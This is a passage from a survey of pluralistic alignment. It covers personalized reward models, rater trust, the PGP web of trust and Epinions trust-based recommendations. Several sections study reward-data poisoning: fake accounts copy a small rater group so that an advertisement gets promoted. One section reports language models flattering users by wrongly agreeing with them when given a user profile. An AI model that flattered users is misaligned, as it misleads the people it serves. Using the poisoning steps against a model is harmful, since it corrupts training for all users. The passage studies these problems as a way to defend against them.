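The shared functions also limit what a new user can express. If the original raters had included nobody from group B, no function would favor Y, and no choice of weights could make up for that. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) uses the same design but allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes. That helps only if an original rater cared about the quality in question.

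### How well personal models predict people's choices

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated conversations with 21 language models. They fitted the shared functions to the choices of 643 people, then tried to predict the choices of 643 others, using about four comparisons from each person to set that person's weights. They also tested two earlier personalization methods: VPL, which infers a hidden code for each user's taste, and PAL, which describes each user as a blend of a few typical users.

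| Method | Accuracy, users in training | Accuracy, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

For new users, VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled reward, but LoRe did not. Personalization can therefore harm the people with the fewest ratings. The test left out anyone with fewer than six conversations, so it provides little evidence about people who rate only once or twice.

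An accuracy of 71% is better than it sounds, because people contradict themselves. If PRISM's raters do so as often as the ten people in the first section, even a perfect model would match only about 80% of their choices. But the gain over pooling varies a lot. On summaries of Reddit posts, with 150 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new one, LoRe reached 66.7% accuracy for new users, compared with 64.3% for the pooled reward.

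Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that personalization works much better when the shared reward functions really differ. Their model has several "expert" reward functions and a router that sets the weight of each for a given prompt. With conventional training, the experts came out nearly alike, so changing the weights for a user did little, and 50 examples per preference raised the score on the RPR test by 9.6 points. When extra training terms pushed the experts apart, the same procedure raised the score by 25.8 points. The extra terms also lowered accuracy on ordinary preferences in a separate test by 2 to 3 points.

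Reward models do less well on a harder test, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote two answers to each of 2,830 users' questions, one that met criteria specific to that user and one that avoided them. Human checkers rated both answers highly for general quality. The best reward model picked the answer that met the user's criteria 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

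But the main test gave the models no information about the user, so that figure shows how far personal criteria overlap with what most people want, not how well the models personalize. Human checkers also rated the rejected answers slightly less helpful (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 to 5.0), and the top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash, was judging its own writing. When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often passed the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely criteria.

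Reward models fine-tuned on personal preference data scored between 49% and 68%. The test put them at a disadvantage because it has only one question per user, and methods like VPL are designed for several comparisons from each person. The test didn't include LoRe.

Even judging whether an answer suits someone else is hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agreed only moderately about this, and that the scores of reward models trained on their ratings had a correlation of about 0.3 with those ratings. The user is the best judge, but with most datasets researchers can't go back and ask the user.

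One alternative is to interview each user at length from the start. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a language model asks a user about examples of an AI agent's behavior, suggests what the user may be reacting to, and checks whether the user agrees. A language model then reads the conversation and acts as that user's reward model. Across two studies with 30 participants, the interviews improved accuracy by 9% to 12% over a version without the guided reflection. The method doesn't use other raters' feedback, so they can distort the result only through what the language model learned in training. But few users will sit through an interview on every subject.

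### Working without raters' identities

LoRe needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, and many datasets don't record this. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose training several reward models whose votes split the way the raters' votes do. Let $p^*$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ for prompt $x$. An ensemble contains reward models $r_1$ to $r_k$ with weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_k$ that add up to 1, and $\hat p$ is the total weight of those that score $y_1$ above $y_2$. The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

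$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) - p^*(x,y_1,y_2))^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses.

In the example, A's reward with weight 2/3 and B's with weight 1/3 match the raters' preferences exactly on every pair among X, Y and Z. A single reward must put all the weight on one option in each pair, so it is off by at least 1/3 on every pair, a squared error of at least 0.11.

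The main theorem is that about $1/\varepsilon$ reward models are enough to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. In a simple version of the argument, we draw $k$ raters at random and use their true rewards. For any pair, the vote share in the sample has variance $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one draw must do as well as the average, so 25 rewards can reach $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of ten percentage points.

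The theorem shows that a small ensemble exists but doesn't provide it. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated one is computationally intractable (NP-hard), even for a single prompt with all the vote shares known. In practice, they train the reward models one at a time, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models had lower error than any single all-or-nothing reward could achieve, and the gains tapered off after about six models.

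That comparison slightly overstates the ensemble's advantage, because an ordinary reward model can also express a 67–33 split through the gap between two scores. But a language model trained hard on a single reward still favors one side, while an ensemble produces several language models. A developer can show users every model's answer, let each user pick a model, or draw one at random in proportion to its weight. In the example, the random draw gives the same result as random dictatorship in the last section.

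The ensemble's members don't correspond to people, however, so nobody can trust or distrust a particular rater. If half of raters prefer short answers and half prefer formal ones, nobody can tell from the vote shares whether these are the same people. The ensemble also reproduces manipulation. With the seven fake accounts added, 44% of all accounts prefer the advertisement W to Z, so a calibrated ensemble gives 44% of its weight to rewards that agree. The paper includes a way to remove extreme members, but a view that 44% of accounts share won't count as extreme.

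*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to individual rewards without knowing raters' identities, though for simulated control tasks rather than chatbots. The method turns each recorded behavior into a list of numbers and subtracts the rejected behavior's numbers from the preferred one's. Principal component analysis then finds a few directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction and its reverse serve as shared reward functions. A new user answers some comparisons, and the directions that best predict those answers get the most weight.

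In a task with four possible goals, this method predicted new users' choices 93.5% of the time, compared with 54.7% for a single reward. A version given the raters' identities did no better, at 93.0%. In a simulated kitchen where each user wanted one of four chores done, the two versions were fairly close, at 72% without identities and 78% with them. But robots trained on the resulting rewards did the right chore in 5% of trials without identities and 66% with them. The two versions also process the recordings differently, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, slightly less accurate predictions can lead to much worse behavior, and most tests of personal reward models for chatbots measure only predictions.

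### Similar raters and trusted raters

All the methods that share reward functions use comparisons from similar raters. If Fay's choices resemble group A's, A's comparisons shape the answers she gets. She didn't choose those people, doesn't know who they are, and can't remove them. Even *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, which uses a delegation graph, sets the trust between voters by how similar their answers are.

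Similarity is easy to fake, because an attacker can copy the ratings of the people they want to reach. (The section on Epinions covers this attack on recommender systems.) In the example, suppose some fake accounts copy group B on other prompts, so the fit gives them B's weights. On this prompt they rank the responses W, X, Z, Y. They have to outweigh only B's three raters. By Borda count within the group, three fakes are enough, since W gets 10.5 points and Y and Z get 9 each. Under pooling, the attacker needed seven. The attack doesn't affect group A, but anyone whose weights match B's now gets the advertisement. Small communities with unusual tastes are therefore the easiest to target.

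The number of accounts the attacker needs also depends on the fitting formula. LoRe weights each account equally when fitting the shared functions, so the attacker gains influence by creating more accounts. Freedman adds up the penalty over all comparisons without dividing by user, so one account that submits very many comparisons could have as much influence as many accounts.

The attacker may not need to imitate anyone, because LoRe learns its shared functions from everybody's feedback. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) warns that poisoned feedback could make a reward favor a political group or unscientific views. It studies a pooled reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, and each of LoRe's shared functions has the same form. If every shared function has the same flaw, a user's own weights don't protect against it.

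Similarity also fails when someone would rather follow a person unlike themselves, as the patient in the first section would rather follow her doctor. LoRe learns the patient's weights from her own choices and uses the same set of weights on every subject. If she tends to prefer a confident wrong answer about a drug, LoRe will match her with other people who prefer it too.

Some new methods do judge raters by something other than similarity. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests measuring how consistent each rater is over time, and when the wording or order of a question changes, and then training on

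$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the penalty on rater $a$'s comparisons. Agarwal, Shejole and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate each worker's competence together with the reward, as *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* does with its trust weights. In each case a rater has one weight, the same for every user. These are global trust scores, and as of December 2026 no published method appears to use personal ones instead.

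A developer could make a small change to the formula, replacing $\text{Reliability}_a$ with user $i$'s personal trust score for rater $a$, but would then have to fit a separate reward for every user. An option that takes less computation would keep LoRe's shared functions and give each user the trust-weighted average of other people's weights. In the first section, Ana's personal trust scores were 1 for Ben and 0.8 for Cora. If Ben has group A's tastes and Cora has B's, Ana gets a weight of 0.56 on A's function and 0.44 on B's, and her best response is Z. Ana doesn't have to rate anything to get these weights, so the method would also help users with few ratings. Attackers could still target the shared functions, and they could now also exploit mistaken vouches. To follow a doctor only on medicine, Ana would need separate trust scores for each subject.

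### Do personal rewards flatter people?

A model trained to please one person may learn to tell that person they are right. The best evidence of this comes from assistants that read a description of the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a claim that may deserve correction, and counted how often 14 language models wrongly agreed. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised the rate by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, and increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect seems to come from the profile matching the user, not from the extra text.

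These experiments changed the prompt, not the reward, so they don't show that reward models fitted to individual raters reward flattery. Such a model would do so only if the rater's own ratings favored flattery, and on average people's ratings favor it only weakly. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 36% of the time and less agreeable 25% of the time. In Community Alignment, which sampled raters in five countries, the figures were 16% and 14%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right, in which case agreeing isn't flattery.

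However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a difference that the average hides, which is that raters favored agreeable answers more strongly in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A pooled reward dilutes that preference with everyone else's, while an individual reward would preserve it for the people who most need correcting.

Defenders can reply that a model can adapt to someone without agreeing with them. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) argues that, in political discussions, a model should recognize a user's views and bring in alternatives where appropriate. It found that models agreed more when they had a memory of the user, but it found no such increase from user context in GPT-5.1. With shared reward functions, a developer could let users adjust tone and detail but fix the weight on agreement or accuracy for everyone. This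 requires functions that people can interpret, which is one reason the separated experts of Wang and colleagues are useful. Trusting other raters might also help, since a trusted expert can disagree with the user, but people may choose to trust whoever agrees with them.

### A jury that returns to one answer

Personal rewards give each user a consistent ranking, but different users get different answers, which is a problem for facts and for decisions that bind everyone. Freedman's proposal uses individual reward models as a jury. The language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Only the rankings count, so jurors can't gain influence by claiming to care more. But because the vote ignores how strongly jurors feel, it also brings back the Pell Grant problem from the last section.

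Freedman compares four voting rules. Plurality picks the response with the most first places. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places and passes those ballots to their next choice. Borda count works as in the last section, and Copeland's method picks the response that wins the most head-to-head contests.

With the nine raters as jurors, all four rules pick X, so using a jury isn't enough to protect group B. The rules pick different responses when some jurors' rankings fall between those of the two groups. Suppose four jurors rank the responses as A does, three rank them as B does, and two put Z first, then X, Y and W.

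| Rule | Winner | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | X | Near-copies of a response split its supporters |
| Instant runoff | X | Can eliminate a compromise that would beat every rival head to head |
| Borda count | Z | Adding near-copies can change the winner |
| Copeland | Z | Adding near-copies can change the winner, and the size of a majority doesn't count |

Freedman uses instant runoff as the main rule because adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change its result. In this jury, instant runoff eliminates the compromise, Z, early because it has only two first-place votes, although Z beats X by five votes to four and Y by six to three head to head.

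The same split appeared in Freedman's simulation, in which jurors with invented moral values from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries answered questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules agreed in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On the other two, plurality and instant runoff usually chose the 16th-century jury's favorite, while Borda and Copeland usually chose the 20th-century jury's.

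The result also depended on which 30 jurors were drawn. For the mixed jury's question about marriage, the most common winner under instant runoff won in only 41% of 200 draws. A larger jury would help, but with six shared functions, doubling the jury lowers the expected bound on sampling error by only about 13%.

Keeping jurors from earlier rounds of data collection is a cheap way to enlarge the jury, but their views go out of date. Freedman proves that if a population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round, keeping jurors from the last $\omega$ rounds adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the gap between the jury and the current population.

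Freedman also suggests that a jury would be harder to exploit than a single reward, because a language model that exploits a flaw in one juror must still score well with the others. The simulation didn't test this. The jurors are also only partly independent, because they all mix the same few functions, and a flaw in one function affects every juror that gives it much weight.

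## PGP: vouching for identities without a central authority

The fake accounts in the last two sections did damage because nobody checked who was behind them. Email had a similar problem. Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, relies on its users to check identities and vouch for one another. Their vouches form a trust graph known as the web of trust.

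Each PGP user has a public key, which is shared with everyone so they can encrypt messages to the user and check the user's signatures, and a private key, which the user keeps secret and uses to decrypt and sign. The system is vulnerable because anyone can make a key and put someone else's name on it. GnuPG's *Key Management*, a chapter from the manual of a free version of PGP, describes the standard attack. Chloe wants to read what Alice sends to Blake, so she replaces Alice's copy of Blake's public key with one she made. She then decrypts each message, encrypts it again with Blake's real key and passes it on.

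Alice can prevent this by meeting Blake and comparing fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the keys. If they can't meet, a third party can vouch for the keys. Web browsers rely on central authorities to certify websites' keys, while PGP lets anyone certify anyone else's key. Once Ana has checked that a key is Ben's, she signs it with her own key to vouch to others that the key and the name belong together.

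### Two users, one key, two verdicts

GnuPG keeps two questions apart. A key's validity is about whether it belongs to the person named on it. Trust in a key's owner is about how carefully that person checks other people's keys before signing them. The user sets this trust by hand to unknown (the default), none, marginal or full, and GnuPG then works out which keys are valid. It accepts a key that meets two conditions:

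1. The user has signed it, or one fully trusted person has, or three marginally trusted people have. Only signers whose own keys are valid count.
2. The chain of signatures from the user's key to this one is at most five steps long.

These numbers are defaults, and users can change them.

Suppose Ben, Cora and Gus have signed Hana's key. Ana and Dev have each met all three and signed their keys, but they disagree about how careful the signers are.

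| Signer of Hana's key | Ana's trust in the signer | Dev's trust in the signer |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Full | Marginal |
| Cora | Unknown | Marginal |
| Gus | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Is Hana's key valid?** | Yes | No, one marginal signature short |

Ben's signature is enough to make Hana's key valid for Ana. Dev needs signatures from three people he trusts marginally and has two, so the key becomes valid for him too if he raises his trust in Gus to marginal.

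These verdicts differ but don't contradict each other, because Dev lacks enough evidence. They would conflict if Ana's contacts vouched for one key in Hana's name and Dev's contacts vouched for another, since Ana or Dev might then be writing to an impostor.

The rule is also more stable than a pooled score. In the section on pooling, adding a near-copy of one response changed the winner. Under GnuPG's rule, a new signature can make more keys valid but can't make a valid key invalid. Changing a trust setting can have wider effects, though. In the manual's example, which requires only two signatures from marginally trusted people, Chloe's key becomes valid when Alice marginally trusts Blake. Because Alice already trusts Chloe marginally, Francis's key becomes valid as well.

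### Validity spreads, but trust does not

Now Hana signs Ivo's key. GnuPG has accepted Hana's key for Ana, but it gives Hana's signature no weight because Ana has never stated how careful Hana is. In the first section, Ana's personal trust score for Cora was 0.8 because Ana trusted Ben and Ben trusted Cora. From the same links in PGP, Ana could learn only that Cora's key belongs to Cora. She also can't see whom Ben trusts, because GnuPG stores trust settings privately and leaves them out of shared keys.

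Zimmermann and Jon Callas write in O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority* that most people, and sometimes even experts, confuse trust with validity.

It also makes long chains rare. To use a chain of five steps, Ana would need a trust setting for each of the four people in between. The GnuPG project's wiki acknowledges that users will probably set trust only for people they know, which leaves one go-between at most. Nakamoto Institute's *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions* suggests that a true web would need some way for the people who sign a stranger's key to vouch for that stranger's signatures too. OpenPGP, the shared standard behind PGP programs, includes "trust signatures" that delegate trust in this way. But Sequoia-PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022) lists details that the standard leaves open, such as what to do when one person issues conflicting trust signatures.

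### Fake keys and careless signers

Fake keys cost nothing to make, and they can sign one another without limit. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, explain why this achieves little. Suppose Mallory makes a false key for Bob and has fifty invented people sign it. The key becomes valid for Alice only if she marks some of those people as trusted signers by hand, and she has no reason to do that for strangers. (The section on EigenTrust covers the harder case, in which trust itself spreads.)

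An attacker does better by deceiving someone Alice already trusts. In a 2011 thread on the Linux Kernel Mailing List, *kernel.org status*, the programmer Frank Eigler objected that a signature doesn't prove how carefully the signer checked the key owner's identity, so reliable identity is "only one hop deep".

Requiring three signatures helps if the signers make independent mistakes. For example, if a good forged passport fools each of them one time in 20, it would fool all three only one time in 8,000. But people often sign keys at "key-signing parties", where they may all look at the same passport. A forgery that fools one of them will then probably fool the others.

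The three signatures may also come from one person. Jägenstedt (2013), in *How to find and verify a trust path*, considered giving marginal trust to every key in the world and requiring many signatures, so that an attacker would have to deceive many people. Daniel Kahn Gillmor, a PGP developer, replied that one person can hold many keys and sign with all of them.

Still, a mistaken vouch does limited damage in PGP. If Ben wrongly signs an impostor's key, Ana may accept that key, but she won't accept other keys on the impostor's word unless she also decides to trust the impostor's signatures.

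### The graph people actually built

Ulrich and colleagues downloaded a December 2009 copy of the public keyservers' database. It held 2.7 million keys, about half a million of them expired or revoked. Only 325,410 valid keys had signed another key or had a signature from one. The core of this web, the largest group in which a chain of signatures runs from every key to every other, had 44,952 keys, which was 14% of the web and less than 2% of the database.

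Chains from the core also reached another 92,000 keys. The remaining 188,000 or so, more than half the web, could not be reached from the core. The core had grown about fifteenfold since January 1996, when *PGP Web of Trust Statistics* put it at 3,100 keys. But the share of keys signed by someone else seems to have fallen, from about a third of keys in 1996 to no more than about 15% of usable keys in 2009.

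Even in the core, the average chain was six steps long, one more than GnuPG accepts by default. The best-placed key could reach 40,100 others within five steps, and three quarters of keys could reach no more than about 30,500. The real numbers were probably much lower, because a chain works only if the user trusts everyone along it. The researchers couldn't check this because users' trust settings are private. Most keys in the core also had only one or two signatures, so three marginally trusted signers could never validate them.

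Three organizations that certified keys in bulk, including the German publisher Heise, had signed about 4,200 keys in the core, but the core didn't depend on them to stay connected. When the researchers deleted the three organizations' keys from their copy of the graph, 42,455 keys stayed connected. Deleting the 240 best-connected keys still left about 40,000. They had to delete about 5,000 keys, starting with the best connected, to cut the core in half.

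The keyservers never deleted anything, so the graph was also full of old information. Leiding and Dähn (2016) point out that earlier methods of measuring trust in the web ignored whether the email addresses in a chain still worked.

### Too much work, then too much junk

Most people never used the web as its designers intended. The main reason, according to the GnuPG wiki, is that few people want to do the work of setting trust levels. Without those settings, GnuPG accepts only the keys a user has personally signed. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, came to regard the whole idea as broken. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2019), he thought that only geeks could understand the web, that it didn't scale, and that it exposed people's social contacts, since a signature implies that two people met on a known date. He preferred "trust on first use", in which a program accepts the first key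 it sees for an address.

In the last week of June 2019, unknown attackers made the public web of trust much harder to use by adding junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, Gillmor and Robert J. Hansen. The keyservers let anyone attach a signature to anyone's key and sent every signature to whoever downloaded that key. According to Neal (2019), a developer at the rival PGP project Sequoia, the attackers added hundreds of thousands of signatures, and each download grew from tens of kilobytes to tens of megabytes. Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019) reports that GnuPG could become unusable when it tried to process such a key.

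The junk signatures didn't make any false key valid, so the rule for judging vouches still worked, but the attackers could overload the system that stored and delivered the vouches. Developers had long known of this danger. In *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding*, Gillmor, writing as dkg, recalls tools for such abuse from years earlier and an attack that put about 5,000 junk signatures on Koch's key.

GnuPG's developers responded with version 2.2.17, released in July 2019, which ignores all signatures vouching for keys from keyservers unless the user changes a setting. *Gnupg2 changes from upstream* says that one package maintainer also switched the default keyserver to keys.openpgp.org, which better resists abuse. The new release hurt people who depended on the signatures. Schwartz (2019), in *[gnupg] 2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, complained that it broke the software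 installer of Arch Linux. anarc.at's *OpenPGP flooding attack mitigations* (2019) recommends replacing keyservers with Web Key Directory, in which the key owner's email provider publishes the key, so users again depend on an authority.

A rating project that stores vouches would need to avoid the same flaw. It could limit how many vouches each account can give, or show a vouch only after the recipient accepts it.

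### Where it lasted

In a December 2025 security discussion, a participant asked whether anything still used the web of trust. Another suggested Debian, a volunteer-built operating system whose developers still hold key-signing parties. Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.

Debian and the Linux kernel both supplement an open web of trust with a curated collection of keys. Wolf and González Quiroga explain in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust* that Debian needs strict authentication because its volunteers are spread around the world, but doesn't want a central authority for trust. They judge an open web insufficient by itself, and Debian combines one with a curated collection of members' keys. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* describes a similar arrangement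 for the kernel, in which a developer needs signatures from two other kernel developers and one administrator, Konstantin Ryabitsev, maintains the collection of keys by hand.

In ordinary PGP, each user is their own trusted seed, the person from whom trust starts to spread. The kernel project settles on a shared set of keys, so its members don't have to judge keys separately. They lose some personal choice but avoid most of the work that ordinary users found too hard.

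It also helps that members of these communities work together for years, meet at conferences, and need valid keys to do their work. In *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, Hansen (2019) worried about how the flooding would affect people who lacked technical skills, but not about kernel developers, because they were skilled and close-knit. Even so, the kernel's web needs continual upkeep. *The PGP Web of Trust in the kernel and SHA-1* (Kleine-König) explains that many of its older signatures use a method that GnuPG no longer considers secure, so developers need to meet and sign keys again.

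Kernel developers also don't treat a signed key as proof of good judgment. They argued about this in 2011, while rebuilding their web of trust after a break-in at kernel.org, the site that distributes the kernel. Thomas Gleixner, posting as tglx (2011), said that signatures establish only a person's identity, not a right to an account on the site. Friesen (2011) argued that if you trust Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, to check a key, you should accept that key as valid even if you distrust its owner. Linux Pro Magazine's *Zack’s Kernel News* reports that Torvalds said "*real* trust comes from people, not from signatures". The community judges a developer mainly by their code and conduct, and uses the key to make sure that new code comes from that developer.

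### From signing keys to vouching for contributors

An attack on a program called XZ showed the limits of open-source projects' defenses. Whoever was behind it spent two years earning the role of maintainer under an invented identity and came close to spreading malicious code very widely. Meeting in person would have made the invented identity harder to keep up, but someone with bad intentions can still get a key signed under their real identity.

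The Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel project, now wants to replace PGP key signing. Its plan uses digital credentials that let developers prove they are real people, and prove whom they know, without publishing the whole graph of who knows whom. A community can also issue a credential limited to one per person. Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) presented the plan to kernel developers on October 7 in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*. They described it as ready for adoption, though the kernel still used PGP. The presenters come from organizations that are building the system, so their claim that it is ready needs an outside test.

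Other projects have started to vouch for something closer to judgment. Willison (2026) describes Vouch, a tool the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released in February 2026 because worthless AI-generated code was flooding open-source projects. People without a vouch can't contribute, and a project can "denounce" bad contributors to block them. Each project decides what earns a vouch. According to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*, projects can also share their lists, so a newcomer to one project may already have a vouch from another.

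These local decisions can easily turn into a global trust score. rosslazer's *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a program that gathers the public lists from across the code-hosting site GitHub and computes one score per person. Vouches from popular projects count for more. The plan was to let projects use the score to approve contributors automatically. But one project may vouch for anyone who has fixed a typo and another only for people it has known for years, and the index counts both kinds of vouch in the same score. An attacker could also target whichever popular project vouches most freely.

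### Checking raters' identities

Suppose an AI developer asks volunteers to rate responses and accepts an account only if its key is valid from the developer's point of view. The seven fake accounts from the earlier example could sign one another's keys, but that wouldn't get any of them in. If a trusted volunteer signs one fake key by mistake, that account gets a vote but can't admit the other six. With one fake among ten raters, the advertisement W averages 0.1 and X still wins with 0.6. But three fakes were enough for some of the attacks in the last two sections, so the checks would have to be strict.

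Valid keys alone wouldn't guarantee one vote per person. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) sets two requirements for resisting Sybil attacks: no two people share an identifier, and nobody holds more than one. PGP doesn't enforce the second. Ulrich and colleagues found that people quite commonly had several keys, such as one for work and one for private use, without any sign of bad intent. The project would have to check whether anyone was voting with more than one key, as well as whether each key was valid.

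A valid key also isn't evidence that its owner gives good ratings. An advertiser could pay seven real people to vote for W. Identity checks also can't settle the disagreement between honest raters in groups A and B. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2006) defines trust as the expectation that someone will keep a particular promise, so trust has to be established separately for each kind of promise. Ana may trust Ben to check a passport without trusting him to judge medical advice. A system that weights raters by their judgment would need a separate trust graph for judgment, even if it used PGP to keep out fake accounts.

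Identity checks can also change whose views count. In the 2011 discussion on the Linux Kernel Mailing List, one developer worried that people who couldn't attend the Kernel Summit would be left behind. Another suggested finding a Debian developer nearby, which is easier in some places than in others. Official documents are a barrier too. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that 1.1 billion people have problems with officially recognized identification.

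If all six of A's raters could get their keys signed but only one of B's three could, B's share of the raters would fall from a third to a seventh. A lottery that serves a random rater's favorite response would pick Y one time in seven instead of one in three. A max-min objective would still choose the compromise Z, as long as at least one of B's raters had a signed key.

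## Epinions: recommendations from people you trust

Epinions, a consumer review site, had a trust graph based on trust in people's judgment rather than in their identity. Its users reviewed cars, books, films and software and rated them from 1 to 5. They could add reviewers whose reviews and ratings they consistently found valuable to a personal "Web of Trust", and put reviewers they disliked on a private block list. The site used both lists to order the reviews each user saw. Researchers later used the site's data to test whether the people someone trusts are a better guide to that person's opinions than people with similar taste, or than everyone together.

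### Trust in place of similarity

The standard recommender of the time, collaborative filtering, predicts a person's rating of a product from the ratings of similar people. It predicts that user $a$ will give item $i$

$$p_{a,i} = \bar r_a + \frac{\sum_u w_{a,u}\,(r_{u,i}-\bar r_u)}{\sum_u w_{a,u}}$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average of $a$'s own ratings, $r_{u,i}$ is user $u$'s rating of the item, and $w_{a,u}$ measures how similar $a$ and $u$ are. Subtracting each person's average allows for the fact that some people give 5s freely and others hardly ever do.

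Suppose Ana's ratings average 3.8, Ben rated a camera one point above his own average, and Cora rated it one point below hers. If Ana's similarity to Ben is 0.25 and her similarity to Cora is 0.75, the formula predicts that Ana will rate the camera 3.3.

The similarity is usually the correlation between two people's ratings of the items both have rated. It can't be computed if they have no rated items in common, which is the normal case on a site with more than a hundred thousand products. *Trust-aware Recommender Systems* (Massa and Avesani, 2007) kept the formula but replaced the similarity $w_{a,u}$ with a personal trust score. If Ana trusts Ben and not Cora, her predicted rating becomes 4.8. A new user who names one trusted reviewer can get predictions almost at once, although she still has to rate an item or two because the formula uses her average rating.

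### How MoleTrust spreads trust

Most people trust only a few reviewers directly, so Massa and Avesani used an algorithm called MoleTrust to extend trust to strangers. It works outward from the user who wants a recommendation.

1. Set a horizon, which is the largest number of steps that trust may travel. Remove loops from the graph, so that each person's score depends only on people closer to the user.
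2. At distance one, use the user's own trust statements, which run from 0 to 1.
3. At each further distance, average the statements of people one step closer, weighted by the user's trust in them:
$$t_{a,u} = \frac{\sum_v t_{a,v}\,t_{v,u}}{\sum_v t_{a,v}}$$
Only people whose own score reaches a threshold, such as 0.6, take part.
4. Stop at the horizon. Anyone further away has no influence.

Massa's *Trust-aware Decentralized Recommender Systems* gives an example, shown here with the names from earlier sections. Ana trusts Ben at 0.8 and Gus at 1.0. Ben trusts Hana at 0.6 and Gus trusts her at 0.9. Ana's trust in Hana is then (0.8 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.9) / (0.8 + 1.0), or 0.77.

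In the personal score from the first section, each extra link in a chain reduced trust by a factor of $\beta$. Averaging does not reduce trust with distance. If everybody along a chain gives full trust, the person at the end gets full trust too, as long as they are within the horizon. Epinions trust was all or nothing, so an average of trust statements there would always be 1. Victor, De Cock and Cornelis explain in *Trust and Recommendations* that Massa's method for yes-or-no data sets the score by distance instead.

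MoleTrust also uses a single number for both the quality of Ben's ratings and his skill at choosing other people to trust. Victor and colleagues illustrate the difference with Jane, who is new in town and trusts Alice to find her a good hairdresser, whether or not Alice can cut hair. GnuPG separates a similar pair of questions.

### The 2007 experiment

Massa and Avesani collected data on 49,290 Epinions users, who had written 664,824 reviews of 139,738 items and made 487,181 trust statements. Of these users, 52.8% had written fewer than five reviews. The researchers hid one rating at a time and tried to predict it from the rest. They measured the average error, in points on the five-point scale, and the coverage, the share of hidden ratings that a method could predict at all. "New users" in the table are those with one to four ratings.

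| Weights in the formula | Error, all users | Coverage, all users | Error, new users | Coverage, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.843 | 51% | 1.094 | 3% |
| Trust, horizon 1 | 0.832 | 28% | 0.674 | 11% |
| Trust, horizon 2 | 0.846 | 60% | 0.833 | 25% |
| Trust, horizon 3 | 0.829 | 74% | 0.854 | 42% |
| Everyone equal | 0.821 | 88% | 0.856 | 93% |

Across all users, no personal method beat counting everyone equally, partly because Epinions ratings hardly varied. About 45% were 5s, the top score, and 29% were 4s, which leaves little to personalize. Even always predicting a 5 gave an error of only 1.008, and predicting each user's own average gave 0.924.

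Trust did best for new users. Similarity almost never worked for them, while predictions from the people they trusted directly had the lowest error in the table, 0.674. But each error covers only the ratings that the method could predict. The 0.674 covers the 11% of cases in which a trusted person had rated the same product, while the plain average's 0.856 covers nearly all cases. Products rated by both a user and someone they trust may be easier to predict, so the table doesn't show that trust beats the plain average on the same ratings. The experiment didn't test the sensible design of using trusted people's ratings where they exist and everyone's where they don't.

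Averaging error over ratings also favors methods that suit the heaviest users. In Massa and Avesani's illustration, one person has 300 ratings and a hundred others have three each, so a method can work well for that one person, fail everyone else, and still have a decent average. When they gave each user equal weight in the average, direct trust had an error of 0.790, compared with 0.843 for a method that counts all raters equally and 0.938 for similarity. Direct trust predicted far fewer ratings than similarity in total, but it made at least one prediction for 47% of users, compared with 41% for similarity. This matters for fairness between raters because more people benefit.

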